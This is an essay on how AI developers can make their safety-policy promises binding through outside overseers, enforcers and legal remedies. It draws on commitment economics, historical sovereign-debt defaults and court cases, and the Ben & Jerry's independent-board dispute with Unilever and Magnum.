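# How an AI developer can bind itself to outside overseers and the public

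## What makes a promise binding on the party that controls everything?

Most leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities call for which safeguards. The developer normally writes this policy itself. It also runs most of the tests, holds the results, decides what they mean and can rewrite the policy afterwards. Economists have long studied how a party in a similar position can make promises that others can rely on. They focused mostly on governments and ordinary firms, but their reasoning applies fairly directly to AI developers.

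Suppose a developer sincerely promises to delay any model whose safeguards are not ready. A year later, it has such a model. Its engineers want six more months to finish the safeguards, but a rival is about to release something comparable, and the company would lose its lead if it waited. Nobody outside the company has seen the test results, and management can amend the policy in an afternoon. This example is hypothetical, but Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026.

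A commitment is a promise about future conduct that the promisor cannot break without meeting an obstacle or suffering a consequence. If the only consequence is a week of bad press, the commitment is weak. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the promisor to keep it even when doing so hurts the promisor. Reneging means breaking, rewriting or abandoning a promise without the consent of the people who received it, so quietly editing the policy is reneging as much as openly breaching it.

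An overseer is an outside party meant to check the developer, such as an auditor, evaluator, regulator or court. An enforcer is a party that can penalize or block a breach and that the developer does not control. A court can be both, but an auditor may see everything and have no power to act on it. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* similarly distinguishes a third party that verifies commitments from one that punishes defectors. Leskelä is writing about bargains between future AI systems and thinks a verifier alone could provide many of the benefits. But that verifier is a vastly more capable system that can judge an agent's intentions in advance, which no auditor can do with a company.

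### Why a sincere promise may not last

A promise can be broken even if nobody lied and circumstances stayed the same. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows how, using a model government that pursues an agreed social objective and knows what its actions will do. If this government picks the best available action at each date, it can still end up with a worse result than one that has to follow a rule. The plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

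Their simplest example is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds there, and people would stay away if they believed the government would never put up dams and levees. But they can predict that once the houses are standing, the government will prefer protecting them to letting them flood. So they build, and the army engineers then put up the levees. Patents pose the same problem. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to refuse the patent and let everyone use it.

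The algebra for two periods shows where the trouble comes from. Let S be the social objective, π₂ the government's later policy, and x₁ and x₂ what the public does early and late. The public's choices follow functions X₁ and X₂, and X₁ depends on π₂ because people act on what they expect. A government choosing at the later date treats x₁ as history and sets

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made at the start satisfies a longer condition:

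(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on what people did earlier because they expected it. By the later date, this effect has dropped out of the calculation. Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the later decision-maker may weigh the entire future correctly. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, thought the surprising part was that the problem can arise without a greedy despot or conflicting goals among citizens.

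The developer's promise to delay also brings benefits early. Researchers who care about safety take jobs there, customers sign contracts, and legislators may hold off from writing a stricter law. A year later, breaking the promise will undo little of this, while keeping it still means accepting the delay and its drawbacks. The same managers, with the same values, can then drop the promise and have a respectable argument for doing so. Their position is worse than that of the government in the model, because a company has a private interest in its lead that the public does not share.

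### Why it helps to be able to tie one's own hands

A company that binds itself gives up options, and *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argues that giving up options can be a gain. In its example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total for a house worth $20,000 to him, so $16,000 really is his limit, and the seller must accept it or lose the sale.

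Someone making a promise uses commitment to reassure the other party, rather than to squeeze them as that buyer does. Schelling pointed to an odd legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued, which helps a company because nobody would lend to it or sign a contract with it if they had no recourse afterwards. He also imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but he has no way to make the promise binding, even though both of them would be better off if he could.

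In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) took up this second, cooperative use, in which the parties give each other safeguards so that they can do business. He called such a safeguard a hostage, which in this literature means anything the promisor values and stands to lose by reneging.

### When reneging pays

A developer that looks only to its own interest will renege when

G > p × q × L + R.

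G is what the developer gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that someone outside sees the breach, q is the chance that a penalty follows if they do, L is the size of the penalty, and R is the future trust the developer expects to lose. R already accounts for the chance that nobody finds out, so raising p probably raises R too. The examples below use invented figures, in millions of dollars, and change one term at a time, leaving out p's effect on R.

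| Change | Expected cost of reneging | Gain from reneging | Does reneging pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.5, q = 0.4, L = 200, R = 30 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 100 | Yes |
| p rises to 0.9 | 72 + 30 = 102 | 100 | No, barely |
| q rises to 0.8 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 100 | No |
| L rises to 400 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 100 | No |
| R rises to 70 | 40 + 70 = 110 | 100 | No |
| G rises to 300 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 300 | Yes |

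Because p, q and L are multiplied together, the product is zero if any one of them is zero. A penalty of ten billion dollars adds nothing if nobody can see the breach. G, the gain from breaking the promise, is largely outside anyone's control. If the gain from skipping a delay was 20 when the developer made its promise, keeping the promise was profitable, so it was easy to make sincerely. A year of competition can raise G to 100 or 300 while the other terms stay the same.

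Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models the simplest case as a game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then honours or abuses that trust. The second player gains more by abusing it, so a sensible first player refuses to trust, and both end up worse off than if trust had been placed and honoured. Suppose the second player can first post a hostage, which he loses if he abuses trust. Raub shows that the second player will post it voluntarily, and the first will trust him, if the hostage is worth more to the second player than the extra he would get from abuse. In the terms above, p and q are 1, R is zero, and L must exceed G.

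A hostage fails to secure a promise when someone misjudges one of these numbers. The economist David Friedman discusses two cases in *The Hostage Problem*. In the Norse myth, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods tie him up only if the god Tyr puts a hand in his mouth to guarantee his release. The gods do not release him, and Fenrir bites. The breach was certain to be seen and punished, but the gods wanted the wolf bound more than they valued Tyr's hand. In the English civil war of the twelfth century, King Stephen took John Marshal's son as security for the surrender of a castle. Marshal broke the deal and remarked that he still had the means to make more sons. Friedman thinks Stephen, like Fenrir, overestimated L, the loss the other side would suffer if it broke its promise. The chance of punishment, q, was also low, because Stephen turned out to be too soft-hearted to kill the boy. An enforcer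 that would dislike carrying out the penalty, such as a government that depends on the developer's models, has the same weakness.

### Four ways of binding

The most direct method is for the promisor to have more to lose by breaking the promise, as Schelling's house buyer did by making a bet with a third party. The stake can be money or reputation. Reputation works only if people know both what was promised and what happened. Friedman points out that a cash deposit tempts the holder to find an excuse to keep it, so the ideal hostage is precious to the giver and useless to the holder. Schelling also saw that the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to call off the bet, which is harder if the buyer has bet with many people.

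A developer can also give someone else a legal right, so that a person harmed by a breach can start proceedings without relying on the developer's goodwill or waiting for a regulator to act. This mainly raises q. A legal right does little if the promisor has nothing to lose in court, like Schelling's contractor who has no assets to pay damages. The promisor may even want the other side to be stronger. According to adambrown.info's notes on Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, medieval rulers had reason to encourage merchant guilds with rights and an effective organisation, because a guild made the ruler's own promises to traders believable, and trade rose after the guilds formed.

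Handing the decision to someone else changes whose incentives matter. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An agent may also have interests of his own. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. For a developer, this would mean letting an outside body decide whether the safeguards are ready. The inequality then applies to that body. If the developer appoints and pays its members, the inequality includes G again.

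The remaining method is to remove the ability to breach the promise. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was on record. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to wreck the island. Some proposed hardware devices would apply this method by stopping a chip from running forbidden work. If the device works, there is no breach to detect or punish. The drawback is that the restriction applies even when there is a good reason to lift it, as when a bank manager needs to open the vault early.

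### What all four need

If the terms of a promise are unclear, the developer can argue that it never broke them. In 1950 the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a cut. Schelling reports that the plan seemed implausible for that reason. An escape clause, which lets the promisor depart from the promise in stated circumstances, may be sensible, but every visible one also weakens the promise.

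Outsiders must also be able to see a breach. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, considers a firm that buys its supplier and promises to let the supplier keep its earnings, to interfere only when that brings a net benefit, and to share the benefit honestly. None of these promises is self-enforcing. The owner runs the accounts, so it can shift profit to itself through depreciation charges and internal prices, and it can misreport the circumstances that would justify interfering. The supplier cannot appeal to an outside judge, because the firm has the final say in disputes between its divisions. A developer that tests its own models against its own thresholds is in much the same position as the owner.

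Schelling also suggests a partial remedy, which is to tie the promise to something observable, even if it isn't quite what people care about. Firms do this when they pay salesmen on sales because they can't measure effort. "No release until an outside evaluator has had the model for thirty days" is easy to check, unlike "no release without adequate safeguards", but a developer could keep that promise and still release an unsafe model.

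The enforcer has to be independent, for the same reasons that King Stephen failed and the house seller could buy off the bet. The promisor must also be unable to amend the promise alone. Schelling noted that American negotiators hold a firm position when a statute limits what they can concede and everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. A developer that can edit its own policy can rewrite the clause so that its later conduct is no longer a breach, in which case p × q × L falls to zero and only R remains.

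Williamson holds that all complex contracts are incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, and cases will surely arise that the drafters of a promise about AI safeguards missed. If the developer cannot change the text alone, there must be a way to amend it through people the developer does not control.

### Would it be better to judge conduct?

Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a developer's declarations of ethical commitment can't show ethical intent unless they reliably go together with ethical behaviour. Outsiders can also draw conclusions from anything a company visibly does or fails to do, even if it never meant to send a message. A critic of binding could go further and say that outsiders should judge a developer's character instead of asking for promises, because a trustworthy developer will act well even in cases nobody foresaw,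 while an untrustworthy one will find a way around any text.

The point about unforeseen cases seems right, and it is a reason to keep watching conduct whatever the company has signed. But good conduct is a weak substitute for a binding commitment when the stakes are high. Williamson observes that most people do what they say most of the time without working out whether it benefits them, and that defection becomes a danger when the stakes are great. Raub calls the extreme case a "golden opportunity", a temptation so large that the prospect of later sanctions is not enough to deter defection. Five years of good behaviour with G at 20 is weak evidence of what will happen at 300, and the people in charge may have changed by then. Outsiders also see only the conduct that the developer lets them see. Rosenstock also worries about signals that companies can fake, and about what happens once companies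 know which signals are rewarded.

Accepting a binding commitment is also unusually good evidence of a developer's intentions. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, describes "tied-hands" signals, which harm the sender only if it is challenged and backs down. A developer that intends to keep its word therefore has little to lose by sending one, unlike a developer that does not. Refusing to send one is weaker evidence, because a sincere developer might think the terms are badly written or fear what its rivals would do while they remained unbound.

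## How did governments escape their obligations, and what later held them?

A government that borrows money also runs the courts, the police and often the mint. It can rewrite a loan and then decide whether anyone may sue over it, so its lenders face a harder version of the problem that outsiders face with an AI developer. Lenders and investors have lost a lot of money this way since the seventeenth century, but they have also found a few arrangements that protected them.

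### England's Stop of the Exchequer, 1672

Lending to the Stuart kings was risky long before 1672. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London in 1617 for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, unilaterally cut the rate to 8%, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number. He broke that promise, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220.

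Charles II, who came to the throne in 1660, had better credit. By 1672 his treasury, the Exchequer, owed over a million pounds on short-term notes that it had promised to repay with interest. Many of the creditors were goldsmith bankers, who held deposits from the public. The king needed nobody's consent to stop paying, and he could dismiss judges at will. Charles suspended repayment. *Stop on the Exchequer* (Smart, 1972) traces the decision to the cost of a new war with the Dutch. The Crown later replaced the creditors' notes with long-term debt.

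The king now would not pay the bankers, and their depositors wanted their money. According to Palgrave's *Exploring Economic History*, the king threatened the bankers with prison unless they immediately returned the deposits that bore no interest. He resumed interest payments in April 1677 but did not repay the principal. Much of the interest was still unpaid in 1688. The creditors litigated for more than three decades before they got a settlement, and by then most of the goldsmiths had gone bankrupt. The blog Tax Research UK reports Milevsky's calculation that the notes had earned an effective return of 0.01% after 34 years.

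Charles had an obvious reason to keep his word, since he would want to borrow again. North and Weingast explain that this reason tends to fail when it matters most, because a ruler who may lose a war, and his throne with it, cares little about what lenders will think in ten years. In the reneging inequality, the war both raises the gain from breaking the promise and lowers the value of future trust. Rulers also reneged when a new source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale and he no longer needed his old lenders. An AI developer that expects to run out of money next year, or has just found a richer backer, could reason in much the same way.

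### Royal debt after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament removed James II and gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. The state still promised lenders that it would repay them with interest, but the king now needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent. Parliament also had the sole right to raise new taxes, and soon gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss a judge for ruling against him.

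North and Weingast argue that these changes let the Crown commit itself credibly for the first time. Parliament assigned a new tax to each long-term loan, so the king did not decide each year whether to pay the interest. In 1694 the subscribers to a large loan incorporated as the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government stopped paying interest on its existing debt, the Bank would have to stop payments too, and the government would have trouble using its current loan. In 1698 the government added a fund to cover any loan whose assigned tax brought in too little.

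Parliament also promised the king enough revenue to run the state, which removed much of his motive for reneging. Earlier parliaments had withheld money in the hope of restraining the Stuarts, but this drove the Stuarts to look for worse ways of raising it. The threat of removal was also credible, since Parliament's side had by then dethroned two kings.

Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, which North and Weingast put at roughly 40% of national output. By 1720 it was £54 million, about equal to a year's output. Interest rates fell more gradually, as North and Weingast's selection of long-term loans shows.

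| Date of the loan act | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £723,394 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,000,000 | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1,200,000 | 8% |
| April 1697 | £1,400,000 | 6.3% |
| July 1698 | £2,000,000 | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1,155,000 | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £500,000 | 5% |
| March 1728 | £1,750,000 | 4% |
| May 1731 | £800,000 | 3% |

Before the revolution the Crown had paid between 6% and 30% on small short-term loans, while Holland was borrowing long-term at 4%. So the new regime's first loans were no cheaper than many of the old ones, and England took about forty years to reach the Dutch rate.

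Sussman and Yafeh's *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006) starts from this delay. They found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and moved with Dutch rates. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), looked instead at private returns on land and capital and found no sign that the revolution had changed them. English private property seems to have been fairly secure well before 1688. Stasavage's *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) examines the role of political parties. The Whigs, whose supporters included many government creditors, gave lenders more confidence than the Tories did, so the cost of borrowing depended on the party in power as well as the constitution.

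Clark's evidence mainly weakens North and Weingast's wider claim that 1688 secured private rights in general and so prepared the way for economic growth. It does less damage to their narrower claim about the Crown's own debts. Sussman and Yafeh weaken that claim too, at least where it concerns interest rates. The volume of lending is better evidence for it. A war made the government want to borrow, and new taxes helped it to pay, but people who had watched the Crown ruin the goldsmiths still chose to lend it many times what it had owed before. They still charged high interest, which is understandable after only a few years of good behaviour by the government.

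Stasavage's point is probably the most useful one for designing a check on a company. A veto protects the people who rely on a promise only while whoever holds the veto wants to use it. Parliament could have voted to default, and might have been tempted to if it had been full of landowners who resented being taxed to pay bondholders. A safety board with the formal power to block a release has the same weakness if its seats can pass to people who want the release to go ahead.

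### The American gold clauses, 1933–35

By the twentieth century the United States had an independent judiciary and a constitutional rule against questioning the public debt. Its bondholders still lost.

In 1918 the American government sold war bonds whose principal and interest it promised to pay "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value". This gold clause was meant to protect lenders if the dollar lost value. A gold dollar then contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths fine, or $20.67 an ounce. On 5 June 1933 Congress passed a resolution allowing the government to settle such debts dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. By then the government had stopped paying out gold and restricted its export. In January 1934 the President cut the gold dollar to 15 5/21 grains, or $35 an ounce.

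John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond and asked for the value he had been promised, which at the old weight of gold came to $16,931.25 in the new dollars. The Treasury offered him $10,000. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Hughes agreed with Perry about the promise. Congress could regulate money and override gold clauses in private contracts, but it could not use that power to cancel the government's own debts. Otherwise, Hughes wrote, the government's word would be "a pledge having no other sanction than the pleasure and convenience of the pledgor".

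Perry nevertheless recovered nothing beyond the $10,000 he had refused. Hughes reasoned that a person suing for breach of contract can recover only his actual loss. Even if the Treasury had given Perry gold coins, he could not have exported them or sold them freely at home, because Congress had lawfully restricted both. Inside the country the coins would have been worth only what they could buy as money, and Perry had not tried to prove that $10,000 in paper bought less than he was owed. Hughes concluded that paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment". The Court of Claims, where Perry had sued, also could not hear a case for only nominal damages.

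Perry had a right, meaning a claim that the law recognises, but no remedy, meaning something a court will order when someone violates that right. Congress had broken the promise with one power and used another, its control over gold, to make the breach look harmless. Justice Stone, who agreed that Perry should get nothing, thought it pointless to tell him that he had an inviolable right. He added that the government could also have withdrawn its consent to be sued. In *Gold Clause Cases*, McReynolds wrote for four dissenting justices, who regarded the measures as confiscation and repudiation.

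The amounts involved may help explain the result. About $21 billion of federal debt carried a gold clause in May 1933, and some $12 billion of it was still outstanding when the Court heard the case. At $1.69 for every dollar, the government would have owed roughly $8 billion more on that remainder. The *Copy of Document Read by Claimant on Oral Argument* also reproduces a newspaper report that the Treasury planned to use a profit of apparently $2.8 billion on the gold itself. It is hard to say how much these sums influenced the justices, and Hughes's argument about damages is coherent on its own terms. But a court is a less independent enforcer than usual when it must order its own government to pay billions in the middle of a depression.

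A developer cannot regulate gold, but it may be able to influence how others measure the harm from a breach. For example, it could skip a promised safety test and then argue that nobody lost anything because nothing has gone wrong yet. If the only remedy is compensation for proven loss, that argument may well succeed until something does go wrong.

### The Port Authority's bond covenant, 1962–77

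New York and New Jersey jointly run the Port Authority, which builds bridges, tunnels and terminals in and around New York's harbour. It cannot tax, so it pays for them by selling bonds, which it repays from tolls and other revenue. In the early 1960s the states wanted it to take over a bankrupt commuter railway. Bond buyers worried that this railway, and others after it, would use up the tolls that secured their bonds.

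To reassure them, both states wrote a covenant into statute in 1962, promising bondholders that the Authority would not spend its pledged revenue on further passenger railways that lost money beyond a fixed limit. The limit was one-tenth of the Authority's reserve fund, or 1% of its total bonded debt. The covenant would apply as long as any protected bonds remained unpaid, unless holders of 60% of the bonds consented to a change. It reassured investors, and the Authority sold $1.26 billion of bonds between 1962 and 1974.

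The states could try to undo the old statute whenever both legislatures agreed to pass a new one. By 1973 the railway was losing $24.9 million a year, above the limit of about $17 million, partly because its fare had stayed at 30 cents since 1962. The states first lifted the covenant for bonds not yet sold, which harmed no one who had relied on it. In 1974, during an energy crisis, they repealed it for existing bonds as well. The governor of New York signed the bill "with great reluctance" and admitted that it overturned a solemn pledge.

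The United States Trust Company sued on behalf of all the bondholders. It was trustee for $200 million of the bonds and held about $96 million of them itself or for clients. New Jersey's courts upheld the repeal as a reasonable use of the state's power to protect the public. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down by four votes to three in *United States Trust Company of New York, Trustee v. New Jersey* (1977), holding that it violated the Constitution's Contract Clause, which forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts.

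Courts read the clause less strictly than its words suggest. They usually defer to a legislature that changes contracts between private parties, for example by giving farmers more time to pay their mortgages in a depression, because it is not a party to those contracts and judges assume it knows more about economic conditions than they do. But a state that rewrites its own debts benefits directly from concluding that the change is necessary. Justice Blackmun observed that a government "can always find a use for extra money". If judges simply accepted the state's claim that it needed the money for a good purpose, the clause would not protect the state's creditors.

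The majority therefore asked whether the repeal was reasonable and necessary. It found the repeal unnecessary because the states could have relaxed the limit without abolishing it, or paid for railways through taxes on petrol or parking. It also found the repeal unreasonable because the need for public transport and the likely losses were well known in 1962, and the states had made the covenant to stop such pressures from draining the reserves. The Court contrasted this with an earlier case in which Texas had limited old rights to reclaim land. In that case, a nineteenth-century law had given speculators windfalls that its drafters had not foreseen.

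AI developers often say that changed circumstances force them to revise a safety promise. Blackmun's test is a good way to judge this claim. If a developer promised in 2024 to delay an unsafe model, when everyone knew that rivals might not delay theirs, then competition two years later is a poor reason to drop the promise. An unforeseen change would be a better reason, as would proof that no smaller revision could work.

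The bondholders did not have to prove how much they had lost, because they were asking the Court to restore the covenant, whereas Perry had asked for money. Proving a loss would have been difficult, since their bonds fell in price for some months after the repeal and then recovered. The state had offered no compensation, so the Court saw no need to value what the state had taken. The Court voided the repeal for existing bonds, which restored the protection the bondholders had bargained for.

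This victory had limits. The dissenters thought the harm too small to justify such close scrutiny, and the majority replied that the states could still take the bondholders' rights if they paid fair compensation. The justices also accepted that a state cannot bargain away its essential powers. It could not, for instance, bind itself to keep a dangerous facility open because bondholders were relying on the revenue. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *United States Trust Company v. New Jersey* (2006) calls the ruling a rare use of the clause against a state since 1934. The bondholders' power to consent to changes may also have been less useful than it looked, because some evidence suggested that the procedure was too unwieldy for their consent to be obtained. When a promise can be amended only through an unworkable procedure, the promisor has more reason to go around it.

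### Spain's renewable-energy payments, 2013–26

Investors paid for renewable-energy plants in Spain expecting the subsidies the government had promised. Under domestic law, the government controlled those subsidies. In 2013, during the European debt crisis and under a new conservative government, Spain cut them for plants that investors had already built. This was the flood-plain problem in reverse, since the solar panels and wind turbines would stay where they were whether or not Spain paid.

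But Spain had joined an international treaty that let foreign investors take it to arbitration, where it could not choose all the judges or change the rules. Investors brought more than 50 cases. Libertad Digital's *Tres casos de las renovables siguen pendientes de sentencia* (2026) counts 27 awards against Spain by April 2026, worth €1.7485 billion. Interest, legal costs and similar charges had brought the total to about €2.3 billion. Three cases were still pending, including one claim for €482 million.

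Spain appears from the public record to have paid very little of this voluntarily, and it is unclear how much investors have collected. Many of the awards came from the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, which can order a state to pay but cannot enforce the order itself. Investors must ask national courts to enforce an award and then find Spanish property that those courts can reach. The European Commission has made this harder by telling Spain that payment would count as illegal state aid, so Spain can present its refusal as obedience to European law.

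American courts have mostly sided with the investors. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, on 29 June 2026 according to Romania Insider's *Washington Verdict*. That article overstates the refusal by treating it as a ruling that Spain's legal arguments were wrong. When the Court declines a case, it lets the lower court's decision stand without ruling on whether it was right. Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases* reported that Spain would keep fighting, focusing on issues the Trump administration had raised.

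More judgments came that autumn. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* describes one won by Blasket, an investment fund, in a dispute that the Japanese company Eurus Energy had begun. El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026) reported that the number of American judgments against Spain had reached 13 by 7 October, and that the latest four added €98.1 million. Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU* (2026) put the enforceable debt at about €935 million.

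Investors have gone to some lengths to collect on these judgments. In 2023 a British court placed a charge or seizure order on a London school owned by the Spanish state. In June 2026 Blasket subpoenaed Adidas, Hilton and others involved in Spain's World Cup campaign for documents. LB.ua's *Іспанія перемогла у суді міжнародних інвесторів у справі про скасовані субсидії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Politico, describes both episodes. It also reports that in October a Belgian court overturned one of the investors' few successes, a ruling that Spain must pay them nearly €76 million. Hanson's *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain* (2026) reports that in November the investors were still defending their American judgments on appeal. They argued that nearly every court outside Europe to consider the awards had rejected Spain's objections.

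The awards have still cost Spain extra charges, which Libertad Digital's list puts at €544.7 million, nearly a third of the original awards. Spain must also worry about which of its foreign assets a creditor will find next. A government that would rather postpone a large bill than pay it today may find this tolerable. An investor who has waited since 2013 has a right, an award and perhaps a judgment, but has not been paid.

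### What separated the promises that held

The English lenders after 1688 and the Port Authority's bondholders were protected because the governments that made the promises could not decide alone whether to keep them. The king needed Parliament's consent, and the two states had to answer to a federal court that neither controlled. Charles II faced no such obstacle in 1672. Perry could go to an independent court, but Congress controlled the market that the court used to measure his loss. Spain lost control of the arbitration but kept control of most of the property it might have to use to pay.

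It also mattered how well the creditors were organised. A single bondholder has little reason to spend years in court over a modest sum, but the trust company could sue for all the bondholders at once. The Bank of England gave the government's lenders a permanent institution with money at stake, and funds such as Blasket can pursue Spain across several countries. Organisation was not enough by itself, however. The goldsmiths litigated for decades, and Spain's creditors are also very determined.

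They lacked a remedy that worked. The Port Authority ruling is the best model for a safety promise, because the court restored the promise itself instead of asking what the breach had cost. If a court could stop a developer from releasing a model until it had run the promised tests, the court would not have to put a price on a disaster that might never happen. Compensation comes after the harm, and for some of the harms people fear from AI, it could come too late to be worth much.

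Unlike a government, a company is subject to a state that can freeze its bank accounts, seize its servers and jail executives who defy a court order. The company cannot dismiss the judge or abolish the kind of damages it owes. A creditor with a final judgment against a solvent company usually gets paid, while a government's creditor may have to search for assets abroad. An AI developer is therefore easier to bind than a king, provided that someone has an enforceable right against the developer and the state is willing to act. A state that relies on the developer's models, or wants the developer to stay ahead of a rival country, may prefer to ignore a breach, as the American government had reason to in 1935.

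## What happened when companies gave outsiders a check on themselves?

Companies sometimes let outsiders overrule them even when no law requires it. They may do so to win a takeover bid, calm angry users or persuade other firms to build on their products. They get these benefits early, but the drawback usually appears years later, when the outsiders want something the company doesn't.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owners, 2000–26

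In April 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever agreed to buy Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns, for $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, wanted the campaigning to continue after the sale, so Unilever agreed to an independent board and wrote it into the merger agreement, which is an exhibit to *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

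The board had eleven seats. Unilever filled one, the chief executive held another, and Unilever had no say in who filled the other nine. It could remove one of those nine directors only if a majority of the directors in the same class asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark if it reasonably found that they would damage the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations, made the final decision on the annual business plan, and could replace the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board.

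Unilever could not amend this agreement without the consent of a majority of the directors from 2000 who were still in office. Its lawyer at the time thought the board would last. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The agreement was much weaker on enforcement. Its text let two directors sue Unilever over a short list of promises, such as staying in Vermont for five years and setting up a $5 million venture fund. That right was narrower than the one Food Online (2000) reported, which was to sue at Unilever's expense if it broke the agreement. Individual directors could also sue over appointments and removals. No director could sue over the social mission, so only the parties to the agreement could enforce it, and one of them was Ben & Jerry's itself,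 which Unilever now owned.

This gap mattered little for two decades, until Ben & Jerry's decided in 2021 to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling its interest in the Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local licensee, who wanted to keep selling there. Ben & Jerry's sued, and DiNapoli and Stempel (2022) reported that a judge refused to halt the sales. According to Food Dive, he found the alleged harm "too speculative to constitute irreparable harm". John Perry's gold-clause claim had failed for a similar reason.

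The two sides settled that December. According to the plaintiffs' later brief, Unilever promised again to respect the board's authority, including over public statements on the social mission. Unilever also agreed to give $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair and $20 million, over at least ten years, to a group that supports Palestinian farmers. The sale stood. Zinger said the settlement had not changed his agreement with Unilever, according to The Algemeiner's *Unilever Resolves Litigation With Ben & Jerry's Independent Board Over Israel Dispute* (2022).

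The independent directors sued again in November 2024, alleging that Unilever had blocked four statements about Gaza. They later alleged that it had also barred an Inauguration Day post for mentioning Donald Trump and pushed out a chief executive who cooperated with the board. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily, as Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports.

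In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice-cream business into a new company, Magnum. Ben & Jerry's merger agreement forbade removing directors, but Magnum got around this by changing the bylaws. The new bylaws set a nine-year term limit that counted past service, and directors also had to sign a new code of conduct. Magnum said the directors who left had become ineligible, not that it had removed them. By late January six of the eight remaining board members had gone, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

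Magnum maintains that the changes fit the merger agreement and are standard corporate governance. It has also accused Mittal of abusive and discriminatory behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. Whether or not the accusation is true, the original design left directors unaccountable. They chose their own successors, and the owner could remove a bad director only if a majority of that director's class agreed. An outside arbitrator with power to dismiss directors for misconduct would have fixed this and left Magnum with a weaker excuse for changing the rules itself.

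The board's lack of enforcement power decided most of the lawsuit. On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement listed the board's powers exhaustively and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). The board was responsible for the mission, but Magnum controlled the company that would have to sue to protect it. The former directors can still sue on their own behalf over payments missed under the 2022 settlement, and they can challenge the new eligibility rules.

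Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation that distributes its charitable money, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). Cohen argues that the company appointed these directors improperly. The foundation says that Magnum has stopped funding it, though Magnum says it remains committed to funding it. The merger agreement had guaranteed the company's charitable contributions for ten years. After that, they were to continue unless the foundation's activities stopped being "reasonably acceptable to Unilever", which left much of the judgement to the owner.

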